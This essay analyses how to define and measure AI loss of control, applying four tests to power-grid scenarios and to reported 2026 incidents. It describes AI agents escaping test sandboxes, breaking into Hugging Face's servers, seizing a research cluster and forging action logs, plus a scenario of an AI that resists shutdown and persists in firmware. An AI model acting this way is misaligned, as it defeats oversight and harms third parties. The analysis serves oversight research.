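Stix and colleagues set the boundary between Deviation and Bounded at a cost of about $1.4 billion. They took a $1 billion threshold from the Department of Homeland Security's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011) and adjusted it for inflation. That assessment reviewed the events most likely to test US emergency preparedness, and it counted a cyber attack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more.

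The boundary between Bounded and Strict is existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The researchers couldn't find a number for this in the literature, so they drew the line at $550 trillion for illustration. That is just above their estimate for extinction, which averages the world's total wealth ($487 trillion) with a $600 trillion figure from Richard Posner, who valued a life at $50,000. For the lethal virus, they multiply the same value per life by the number of deaths in a population of 8 billion. By that method, extinction would cost $400 trillion. The difference is less than one point on the scale, so the choice of method matters little.

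Because the scale compresses the numbers, Bounded runs from $1.4 billion to $550 trillion, a factor of nearly 400,000. It includes both a large theft and the death of a third of humanity, which are 31 points apart, while the deaths of a third of humanity and of everyone are only about 4 points apart. No government could use one emergency plan for the whole Bounded range. Stix and colleagues expect further research to divide it into narrower categories.

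### Why "CyberChain Reaction" counts as Bounded

Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux published "CyberChain Reaction" in 2025 as one of several short scenarios about near-future AI. In it, organisations rapidly adopt an AI system for cybersecurity. Incidents fall dramatically, and by 2027 organisations across many sectors rely on the system.

In 2028 the system starts to pursue perfect security. It floods security teams with alerts and acts without waiting for them. It classes human delay as a risk and locks administrators out. Its measures disrupt government, banking, healthcare and transport. When people try to shut it down, it treats the attempt as a threat and restricts their access further. Hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI remains in backups and in firmware, the low-level software that runs hardware, and it resists removal.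 Recovery is slow because there are few staff and the records are inaccessible, and the United States asks other countries for aid.

Stix and colleagues argue that this fits both of the definitions they rely on most. It meets the EU Code's test because the administrators can't reliably direct the system, and the test in Bengio's report because the system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They don't class it as Strict because people can still regain control eventually, however slowly. It is also a partial loss of control if, as they assume, the damage is limited to the United States, since people elsewhere still have working institutions and can help.

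The cost estimate contributes little to this conclusion. The researchers calculated it by imagining two past hurricanes hitting the entire United States. Hurricane Maria did about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, or 87% of the island's GDP, and the same share of US GDP is $25.4 trillion. A similar calculation for Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York and New Jersey, gives $1.28 trillion. The average is $13.3 trillion, which scores 89 on both axes.

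That calculation leaves out how hard the AI was to remove. If the scenario had ended with hospitals still running very slowly and nobody able to remove the AI, the score, based on the same hurricanes, would presumably have been the same. The scenario is Bounded because of how it ends, which a reader could have worked out without the formula.

### Whether $1.4 billion is the right lower boundary

As Stix and colleagues say, the $1 billion figure was the highest economic threshold in the 2011 review. For a cyber attack with physical effects, the Department of Homeland Security set the threshold at $100 million or a single death. That threshold seems to fit AI systems that run an electricity grid better, although a malfunction isn't an attack. The review had no entry for grid failure, but its participants suggested adding one to a later edition.

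The choice of threshold can change how an event is classified. Suppose that the region in case C, where AI systems ignore an order to stop in one grid only, uses 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a day. In their own grid scenario, the researchers valued each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000. At those prices, a complete blackout would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion a day and pass the $1.4 billion threshold after 22 to 34 hours. It would pass the $100 million threshold within two and a half hours, and the first death would count immediately. Under the higher threshold, the event might be a Deviation on Monday night and a Bounded loss of control by Tuesday night, although the operators had no more control on Monday than on Tuesday.

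The playbook also uses the Department of Homeland Security's number for steps that the department itself avoided. The department assessed six kinds of harm separately, including deaths, economic costs and psychological distress, because it judged that combining them into one measure was infeasible. It put no dollar value on deaths. It considered only events with a distinct beginning and end, and left out persistent problems such as drug trafficking. A threshold from that review gives some indication of which sudden disasters the US government considered nationally important in 2011, but it is a poor guide to how long an AI system might resist removal.

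Stix and colleagues say that none of their boundaries is exact, and Apollo's summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes the taxonomy as "approximate rather than numerically sharp". Apollo argues for keeping the degrees apart because they call for different laws, standards and responses, and because people who confuse them may overreact to small failures and under-prepare for serious ones. This argument is sensible and doesn't depend on the dollar figures. Neither does the researchers' practical advice, which is mostly about limiting where organisations deploy AI and what they let it do.

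### Whether a Deviation is a loss of control at all

Stix and colleagues include Deviation as one of the three degrees, but they conclude that it falls short of loss of control, and for most of the playbook they use "loss of control" only for Bounded and Strict. They give two examples of Deviation. In one, an AI system deleted an entire database after its user had told it not to change anything. In the other, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without asking, when the user only wanted to know the cheapest option.

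Their first argument is that none of the 12 scenarios falls below the $1.4 billion line, so writers on loss of control must have larger events in mind. This is weak evidence, because the researchers chose works that discuss the implications and possible threats of future AI progress, and people who write about such threats rarely describe minor incidents such as an unwanted purchase in detail.

Their second argument is better. Under the EU Code, a systemic risk such as loss of control must have a significant impact on the European market and be able to spread at scale, and a deleted database meets neither condition. This supports a narrow reading of the Code, but it doesn't settle what "loss of control" should mean elsewhere.

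In both examples, people could easily stop the system afterwards, which is a good reason not to call them losses of control. The low level of harm is a weaker reason, because the hidden, waiting copy that an injury threshold misses might also do almost no harm for months, even though nobody could stop it. That case fits neither Deviation, which requires both little harm and easy containment, nor Bounded, which requires great damage.

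### One cost for both axes

The plot can't show such a case either, because the researchers use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. Each scenario gets the same score on both axes, so all 12 lie on a diagonal line.

This means that a severe event cannot score low on persistence, even if it is brief. Suppose an AI system at a chemical plant released a toxic gas that killed thousands of people, and the operators shut everything down within the hour. The deaths would count as a high cost, so the event would also score high on persistence.

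It also rules out mild but lasting events, as one of the 12 scenarios shows. In "The Cynical Email Helper", which Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell describe in *TASRA*, an AI writing assistant gradually makes a large part of the population anxious about written communication and quick to take offence. It takes years for everyone to notice the pattern, and by then many people have become excessively distrustful of others. To estimate the cost, the playbook assumes that one more American adult in every hundred develops an anxiety disorder, which adds $6.32 billion a year to medical costs. The scenario therefore scores only 66 for persistence, the second-lowest of the 12. Ten years of the same costs would score 73, still lower than the three-month blackout.

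Stix and colleagues defend using cost as a measure of persistence by citing evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises cost more than shorter ones. This evidence shows that duration affects cost, but cost alone isn't enough to infer duration, because a short event can cost as much as a long one if it is more destructive while it lasts.

The researchers anticipate much of this, explaining that few scenarios contain enough detail to estimate persistence separately. They consider severity and persistence roughly equivalent for the 12 events on the graph, and they put events for which the two diverge at the top of their list of questions for future research. That is a fair answer for a first attempt, but it means the written definitions of the degrees are more useful than the graph.

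Uuk and colleagues summarise the taxonomy by describing Deviation as low in both severity and persistence, Bounded as high in severity and low in persistence, and Strict as high in both. On this description, persistence alone separates Bounded from Strict, but the original plot doesn't show that. All eight Bounded scenarios score as high for persistence as for severity, and the written definition says that Bounded events are difficult to contain. An official who read only the summary might plan for a disaster that ends quickly once somebody switches off the AI, which is not what happens in "CyberChain Reaction". Uuk and colleagues may mean only that a Bounded loss is less persistent than a permanent one, which would be correct.

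### Strict loss of control without extinction

Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their study, but two of their four Strict scenarios come from arguments about it. Dung defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future, and considers extinction its most likely form. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls extinction "one salient route" to disempowering people, which allows for other routes. Stix and colleagues priced both scenarios as extinction, so all four Strict scenarios have the same cost.

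In practice, the researchers treat Strict loss of control more narrowly than their stated boundary implies. Existential catastrophe can include outcomes that some people survive, and their example is a nuclear winter that causes a prolonged collapse of agriculture. They also describe the boundary as the point where humanity "loses control over its future in an absolute sense". By that description, a world of 8 billion healthy people who could never again overrule their AI systems would be a Strict loss of control. Yet their executive summary describes Strict events as those that result in human extinction, and their cost estimate for the category assumes that everyone is dead.

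Cost is a particularly bad measure for a world like that. If the AI systems managed the economy well, the loss might cost nothing, or people might even become richer. Stix and colleagues list how to quantify disempowerment without extinction as an open question, and they suggest measuring severity by people's health or wellbeing instead of cost. Either would probably suit the email assistant case better, but neither would capture the loss if people were comfortable and had no say.

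### Harm is not the same as the extent of the loss

The scores also don't measure how much of society is out of human control. In the $14.4 trillion scenario, an AI system escapes into data centres around the world and helps terrorist groups make biological weapons. Humans still control almost every government, company and power station when the attack begins. If AI systems instead ran all of a country's public services, ignored every order and did an excellent job, a huge part of society would be out of human control, but the cost might be close to zero.

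The four grid cases have the same problem. In case B, nobody can run the grid without the AI, but the power stays on, so there is no event to rate. Case C could be a Deviation or Bounded, depending on how long the power is off. Case D is the most awkward because its AI systems would score no higher than a well-run utility until they do some damage, even though they hold enough resources to block recovery anywhere.

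Stix and colleagues were writing for officials who have to decide which risks to address first, so it makes sense that they measure harm. They also recognise that control can be lost before any damage appears. They call this a "creeping problem" and warn that it may be difficult to identify when control was lost, especially in advance. Their scale can't help identify that point because it starts from the damage.

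A definition without degrees can avoid this difficulty. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) defines loss of control as people no longer being in control of an AI system and its effects. Case D would meet that definition before the AI systems had harmed anyone. But case C would meet it too, so the two cases would again have the same name.

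## When AI systems govern only part of society, is that part out of human control?

AI systems can run part of society while people keep control of it. A region that lets AI run its electricity grid, but regularly practises taking the grid back, has only delegated the job. The grid is out of human control if people can't take it back, or can do so only after serious harm or by giving up something they can't live without. Judging this requires first working out how far the loss of control extends, because that determines who remains outside it and can help.

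### Where the edges of a partial loss lie

The simplest partial losses of control are limited to one sector, such as electricity, or one territory, such as a province. The loss in case C, where AI systems in a single power grid ignore an order to stop, is limited in both ways.

Other losses of control would be harder to map. A loss can cover only the people whom one system governs, and not their neighbours. Chin and colleagues mention AI in the Netherlands that wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud. If officials had been unable to stop such a system, the loss could have affected applicants throughout the country but not other residents. A loss can also cover one institution, such as a bank whose managers can no longer control its AI agents, or one type of decision. A government that relied on AI recommendations about when to use military force, another of Chin and colleagues' examples,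 could still run its schools and hospitals as before.

A loss of control can also cover resources, such as money, land or computing power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) imagines humanity keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People would keep nearly everything they have today, but only a tiny fraction of the galaxy's resources.

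Two losses of control of the same size can differ in how easily people could recover from them, depending on whether AI systems have taken over a territory or a task. Suppose that AI systems run a tenth of the world's electricity grids, all in one territory, and nobody there can run them by hand. Grid operators elsewhere still know how to do the job and could come to help. Now suppose that AI systems instead do a tenth of the work in every grid on Earth, such as balancing supply with demand from second to second. After a generation, there may be nobody left anywhere who knows how to do that task and could help.

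### Four tests for one part

Once the edges are clear, four questions help to decide whether the part inside them is out of control.

1. Withdrawal: can people take away the AI systems' authority to act?
2. Timeliness: does the withdrawal take effect before serious harm?
3. Substitution: once the AI systems stop, can people run the function themselves before its absence becomes intolerable?
4. Verification: can people tell whether they have succeeded?

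*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece about military AI, comes close to proposing all four. Governments have already accepted the first in principle. According to the article, 47 states had endorsed a US-led declaration by November 2023 that commits them to being able to disengage or deactivate military AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

Withdrawing authority from AI systems is harder when they pass work to each other. The article describes a hypothetical logistics system whose operator discovers unreliable data and suspends the system's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface shows the operator a confirmation, but an agent that had received some of the work keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. The order withdraws the system's authority only if it reaches every delegated process and every queued job.

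Timeliness covers the whole response. People have to notice the problem, decide what to do, deliver the order and confirm its effect, so the condition is:

time to detect + time to decide + time to deliver + time to confirm ≤ time until serious harm

The article warns that a good average can hide a failure. Suppose that serious harm would begin two hours after a grid's AI systems malfunctioned. If operators retake the grid in 45 minutes in nineteen drills and take five hours in the twentieth, their average is just under 58 minutes, but they were too late once. When events move too fast for anyone to react, people can still pass this test by setting limits in advance, as they do with circuit breakers, provided that the AI can't rewrite or bypass those limits.

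Substitution also depends on time. People pass if they can get the function running again without the AI within the time they can go without that function. If a museum's AI audio guides stop working, visitors can do without them indefinitely, so it doesn't matter if nobody can replace them. If an AI runs a region's power grid, the hospitals have generator fuel for four days, and new grid operators need three years of training, the region fails by a wide margin. People don't have to match the AI's performance to pass. A manually run grid may waste fuel and still keep the hospitals open. People can also replace the AI with another AI system that they control, although two systems built on the same model might well fail together.

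To verify that they control an AI system, people need evidence that doesn't come from that system. Eurasia Review recommends using records that the AI cannot alter, taken from the systems that grant permissions, carry out actions and register their effects. It distinguishes three findings: the AI exceeded its authority, people failed to contain it in time, or the evidence is missing or unreliable. In the last case, control is unverified but not necessarily lost. The article argues that the organisation should then have to justify letting the AI continue, and should reduce the AI's permissions in the meantime. That seems right for weapons and power grids, but it would be excessive for a system that recommends films.

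A part of society is out of human control if people can't withdraw the AI's authority over it, or can't do so in time. If people fail only the verification test, they don't know whether that part is out of their control. The tests overlap with the four aspects of control that Chin and colleagues describe, but they apply specifically to the moment when people want the AI to stop.

Substitution is the easiest of the four to challenge, because it seems to apply to ordinary machines too. No bank could return to paper ledgers over a weekend, yet nobody thinks that banks have lost control to their databases. But a database doesn't make choices that the bank might want to overrule. When a machine decides which power stations run and which districts lose power, the people who depend on it need some way to refuse its decisions. If they can't correct it, they can only refuse by shutting it down, which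 isn't a real option if they can't survive without it.

### The tests applied to the grid

| Test | Case A: people can retake the grid within an hour | Case B: nobody can run the grid without the AI | Case C: the AI ignores an order to stop, in this grid only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Pass | Pass, but at the cost of a blackout | Fail |
| Timeliness | Pass, if serious harm takes more than an hour | Pass for stopping the AI | Fail |
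| Substitution | Pass, as the drills show | Fail | Depends on whether trained staff remain |
| Verification | Pass, if the records are independent of the AI | Pass for stopping the AI | Pass, if the failure is visible |

Case A passes only if the operators have automatic limits on the equipment as well as their drills. A faulty instruction to a large transformer could do damage within seconds, in which case an hour would be far too long.

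In case C the region has lost control of its grid, even if the power stays on. Whether people can replace the AI still matters, because it determines what happens if engineers physically disconnect it. Trained staff could restore power within hours, but without them the region would be worse off than in case B, since it would have neither the AI nor anyone to replace it.

Case C has two versions, depending on whether the operators can tell that their order failed. If the AI systems openly carry on, everyone knows that it failed and can call for help. If the control room receives a false confirmation, as in the logistics example, the operators may go home. The AI has no more control over the grid in the second version than in the first, but it may have several more days before anyone tries to remove it.

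### The hard case: nobody resists, but nobody can take over

People can reasonably be said to be still in control in case B, because the AI systems follow every instruction. Officials can tell them to favour hospitals, close a coal plant or buy more power from the next region, and the systems do it. The officials set goals and reliably achieve them, so they are in control by Chin and colleagues' definition. People also routinely depend on skills they lack without losing control of their lives, as patients do with surgeons. If every irreplaceable AI system counted as a loss of control, regulators would have so many cases that they might overlook the ones where a system doesn't stop when told to.

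The opposing argument is that the officials' control lasts only as long as the AI follows instructions. They are most likely to want to take over when it no longer does, perhaps because of a faulty update rather than resistance. At that point they can either put up with its decisions or black out the region. The patient is better off because there are other surgeons. Saying that people can *reliably* stop a system should mean that they could stop it when they needed to, and in case B they could not.

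The second argument is stronger for anything people can't do without for long, so case B is best described as a partial and passive loss of control. It is also the easiest kind to recover from. The AI systems keep the power on and don't interfere, so the region can use those years to train new operators, while nobody can count on having that time in case C.

This also helps to date a gradual loss of control. Suppose the region once had forty trained operators and could have restored manual control in a day. After most of them retired, it would have needed two weeks, and after the last one left, three years. If its hospitals can manage for four days, the region lost control while most of the operators were retiring, when R passed E, even though no AI system did anything unusual. An inspector could have calculated this from staff lists and fuel stocks.

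### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Two regions that both lose control of their grids can lose very different things. Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment, based on two meanings of "power".

Power over people is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. It doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who fills which position, but with their consent and for their benefit. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but he suggests that one factor is whether its holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or without regard to those interests. On this view, AI systems could dominate people merely by having such power, although Bales concentrates on cases where they use it.

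Power *to* do things is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. Incapacitation occurs when AI systems undermine people's power to build good lives, for instance by depriving them of food, shelter or social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. It can occur even if everyone is comfortable, as in the Milky Way example.

In the grid example, these forms can occur separately. If the AI systems in case C divert electricity from homes to data centres, they incapacitate the residents without ordering anybody to do anything. If they threaten to cut off any town that sends in engineers, they dominate the residents, who may still have all the electricity they want. In case B, the residents are neither incapacitated nor dominated, but they lose an effective say over their energy supply because they can't refuse the AI's plan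 once it stops taking corrections. This loss resembles disenfranchisement on a small scale, although Bales defines the term for humanity as a whole.

His paper is also about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. He sets aside the slower route of case B, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines.

Bales's distinction between power over others and power to do things shows why how much AI systems run is a poor guide to what people have lost. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses. But one party can gain power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential, and the patients can do more too. Similarly, an AI system that halves blackouts could increase its own capabilities and everyone else's. Whether people have lost anything depends on how the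 AI systems acquired their power, what they do with it, and whether anybody could stop them.

In the Milky Way example, an extreme case, Bales notes that some would deny that people are disempowered at all, because they can still build a flourishing society on Earth. He leaves the question partly open because he thinks it is hard to separate from whether the outcome is undesirable. Under the tests, the answer is narrower: people there control Earth but not the galaxy, whether or not they mind.

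### If people chose to delegate, have they lost anything?

If a region votes to let AI run its grid, one could argue that handing over the job is itself an exercise of control, and that an outsider who calls it a loss is overriding the choice of the people concerned. People often make binding choices. They sell houses they can't demand back, and companies hand pension funds to trustees they can't instruct.

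The objection is right about case A and most uses of AI today, where people can change their minds, but it is weaker when they can't. The company that appointed independent trustees gave up control of the pension fund by doing so, even if it had excellent reasons. A court can still remove those human trustees, but there is no such check on an AI system whose authority nobody can withdraw. Many of the people who live under that system may have been too young to vote when it was given that authority.

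Operators also often hand over authority without meaning to, so *Signals in the Noise* proposes monitoring how people react to an AI agent as well as what the agent does. In the grid, this might mean counting how often operators reject the AI's recommendations. If the rate falls from one in twenty to almost none, the AI may have become very good, or the operators may have stopped checking them. Asking operators to explain some of the decisions they approved would help to show which explanation is right.

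Consent therefore affects whether a loss of control was legitimate and who is to blame for it, but not whether it has happened.

### How large is the part?

News reports and officials will want to know how much of society AI systems govern. Any share of this kind depends on what it counts. Suppose that someone lists all of a country's functions and gives each a weight w. They set u to 1 for functions that fail the tests and 0 for the rest. Then:

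uncontrolled share = sum of (w × u) / sum of w

The weights could be each function's economic output, its computing power, the number of decisions it involves, the number of people it affects or how critical it is. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two situations.

Suppose a country of 10 million people has lost control of the AI systems that run online shopping nationwide. In a second scenario, it has instead lost control of the electricity grid in a region where 3 million people live.

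| Measure | Online shopping, nationwide | Electricity grid, one region | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of national output | 6% | 0.6% | Shopping |
| Share of computing power | 20% | 0.2% | Shopping |
| Decisions per day | 400 million | 2 million | Shopping |
| Share of people affected at all | 90% | 30% | Shopping |
| Share of people without heat, water or medical care within a week | 1% | 30% | Grid |
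| Critical functions lost | None | One, in one region | Grid |

The loss of online shopping is ten times as large as the loss of the grid when measured by output, but losing the grid puts thirty times as many people in danger within a week. If the measure is "people affected", either loss could rank as larger, depending on whether the count includes everyone who has to wait for a parcel.

Output is similarly ambiguous. The 0.6% is what the grid itself earns, but almost everything else in the region needs electricity. If the region produces 28% of national output and nearly all of that would stop without electricity, then the grid is more than four times as important as online shopping when measured by the output at stake.

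Counting decisions is probably the least informative measure, because it gives a minor price change the same weight as an order to disconnect a city. Computing power is easier to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much people depend on a system, since a simple program can operate a switch that many people rely on. It may be more useful for estimating how much an AI system could do if it resisted attempts to recover control. For an emergency planner, the number of people in danger and the critical functions lost are better guides, although officials will disagree about which functions are critical and might leave out payment systems until a failure stops people from buying food.

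The same problem arises with single jobs. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 estimates how much of each occupation its Claude models can perform. It weights each task by how often Claude succeeds at it and how important it is to the job, which changes how exposed to AI jobs appear. If an AI system can do nine of a grid operator's ten tasks but can't restart the network after a total blackout, saying it covers 90% of the job is misleading.

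### Anthropic's index: delegated work that people still supervise

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported the share of the company's AI research and development done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

The first of these measures, a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above,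 so people were closely directing Claude on roughly another 64%. None of the work that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

The 26% is therefore a share of delegated work, and applying the four tests suggests that people hadn't lost control of it.

- Withdrawal: a person supervises each task at this level, so somebody is in a position to stop it.
- Timeliness: Mint reports that all the agents' actions pass through a monitor before they take effect, usually within seconds. In August the monitor analysed more than 1 billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total.
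- Substitution: Claude led almost none of this work six months earlier, so most of the people who used to lead it probably still remember how. They would presumably work more slowly without it.
- Verification: this is the weakest point, because people see so little of what the agents do.

About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A second monitoring system reviews their work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 high-priority cases a week then reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people review around one case for every one to two million transcripts. They have to rely on automated monitors to choose the right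 cases. This may work well, just as programmers rely on compilers to translate their code into instructions they never read. But if the monitors missed a type of misbehaviour, the 50 cases might not reveal it.

Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used AI to rate work that AI had helped to produce. Business Today reports that the company acknowledges the risk of doing so and the lack of a standard method. The 26% is best read as one company's estimate of its own work, and it isn't comparable with a rival's figure based on different records.

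Claude's share of the work at Anthropic depends heavily on how it is measured. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the share of code in May, three months before Claude led 26% of the research and development. Both figures can be true because a person can plan and direct work for which Claude writes nearly all the code. Neither measures how much control people have. The article's report that human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more is more relevant to control. If reviewers respond by approving code they don't understand, Anthropic could lose some control without either percentage changing.

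### Whose control counts?

Anthropic's staff can run the four tests on Claude's work, but the public mostly can't. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that outside evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

Outside reviewers can only partly help. METR, a non-profit, wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic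 co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argued that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

That is a plausible reason, but the public still has to take much of the company's control on trust. Anthropic's staff can still stop the systems, so this isn't a loss of control to AI. But outsiders would struggle to distinguish a company that is in control from one that wrongly believes it is.

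A utility might be unable to stop its grid's AI systems while the government can still cut power to the data centre that hosts them. The utility has then lost control of its grid, but the public hasn't, provided the government can actually intervene and keep the hospitals running afterwards. A regulator that can only fine the utility doesn't meet this condition, because the utility already wants to stop the AI systems and can't.

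How much a loss of control matters also depends on who loses it. Bales observes that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from a society losing democratic control. The tests would give the same result in both cases, but many of the dictator's subjects might welcome the change, though their view could shift depending on what the AI systems did next.

It makes sense to run the tests separately for the organisation that operates the AI systems and for the public bodies that answer to the people affected. If only the operator fails, the public bodies need to step in while they still can. If only the public bodies fail, the operator could still carry out a shutdown, so the remedy is mostly political, such as a law that gives inspectors access and lets them order one. If both fail, recovery depends on people further away, such as grid operators in the next region or another country's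 government.

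## Were the AI incidents of 2026 partial losses of control?

During 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked companies and people that nobody had meant them to target. None of these incidents was nearly as serious as losing a region's electricity grid, but each raises the same question of whether the people responsible could stop the agents before they did serious harm. OpenAI could not do so when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so that intrusion was a partial loss of control, though small and brief. The other cases are harder to judge.

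As far as the published accounts show, none of these agents kept running after staff tried to shut it down. The main problem was that staff did not know what the agents were doing.

The figures below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report, and from AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Those for Anthropic come mostly from *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank.

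| | OpenAI: Hugging Face | OpenAI: its own research systems | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | About 700 agents; 41 of Hugging Face's server workers | A software package service, then one research cluster | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | 6 runs, which reached 3 organisations |
| Duration | 11–13 July | 26 June–5 July and 13–20 July | 25–28 July | Earliest run in April |
| Time to detection | 8 days | 9 days, then 6 days | Up to 3 days | Up to about 3 months |
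| Detection to containment | 1 day for the tests, 10 days for the last version of the model | Same day, then about 1 day | 1 hour | Anthropic found the cases in a review of past runs |
| Harm | Stolen credentials, limited internal data, four private code repositories | An outage and a cluster to rebuild | None found | User data taken, records deleted, malicious software on 15 systems |

### The Hugging Face intrusion

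The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. It had left off many of the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full capabilities. On 8 July, agents exploited flaws in an internal service that stores software packages, which gave them internet access and a place to leave each other messages.

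Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They concluded that the agents were mostly looking for clues about ExploitGym's automated scorer. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

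How long it took people to notice depends on which people one means. OpenAI lists several earlier moments when somebody saw part of the problem:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board. On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
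- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the package service, responders found that someone had gained administrator rights over it. They took it offline that day, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- On 19 July, another alert started the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face a day later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded to some of them sooner. However poor the decision of 27 June looks now, it was not itself a loss of control, because staff knew about the run and could have stopped it but chose not to.

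From 8 July onwards, however, nobody at OpenAI knew that the agents were online again, or that they were attacking another company. OpenAI passes the withdrawal test because staff were able to stop the runs as soon as they tried. It fails the timeliness test because the agents had held Hugging Face's credentials and private data for about a week by the time of the alert on 19 July.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company improved at least some of its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they are likely to do well on that same incident.

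The case is also weak on verification. Some agents worked out how to falsify the record of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the examples they saw were small trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. But a successful forgery would be hard to spot, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out having missed some.

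Hugging Face also lost control of part of its own servers, although it had never given the agents any authority. It cut off their access on 13 July, about two days after they first ran commands on its machines. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. The company was also somewhat lucky, because activity had already dropped on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment for reasons the investigators couldn't establish.

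Hugging Face's timeline covers four and a half days and about 17,600 actions, according to IST. OpenAI gives a shorter period, which seems to leave out the preparation, such as the search for exposed passwords.

### Did the agents take over a large part of OpenAI?

Stuart Russell made a broader claim in November 2026. The Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that the agents that broke into Hugging Face then "came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI as well", but the published evidence supports only a much narrower claim.

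According to OpenAI, agents gained full administrator access on 19 July to one research cluster, a group of computers that ran the virtual machines for its tests. From there they obtained credentials for some of OpenAI's cloud services and may have exposed a limited part of its internal systems to the internet. OpenAI doesn't give the cluster's size, so it could be a larger share of the company's computing power than it sounds. But OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or on how its products worked, which would be surprising if agents had taken over much of the company.

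OpenAI attributes the takeover of the cluster to a different set of agents, which ran on another internal model in a separate test. They used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

Administrator access let the agents change the system but didn't lock out OpenAI's staff. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, ended six of their processes and disabled 311 message repositories, then began to rebuild the cluster. For about a day, agents and staff both had full access to it. OpenAI had therefore lost exclusive control of one cluster. It had earlier lost exclusive control of the package service, where agents held administrator rights for nine days in June and July and for about another week from 13 July.

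All of this comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in making the damage look small. Wijk and colleagues can't confirm or refute Russell's claim because the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure was outside their remit. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. They say the agreed period began on 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. Either way, the period ended six days before agents took over the cluster. Russell is right that OpenAI lost control of some of its computing infrastructure, but the evidence doesn't show that it was "a big chunk".

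### AISI's test

AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks it uses to test hacking ability, in order to compare the networks. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions it found, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. IST gives the total as 17, with 15 from Mythos 5, but AISI's own count is the better one to use.

Besides trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project, the main agent sent harmful files to real people. One agent posted public offers to help other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up.

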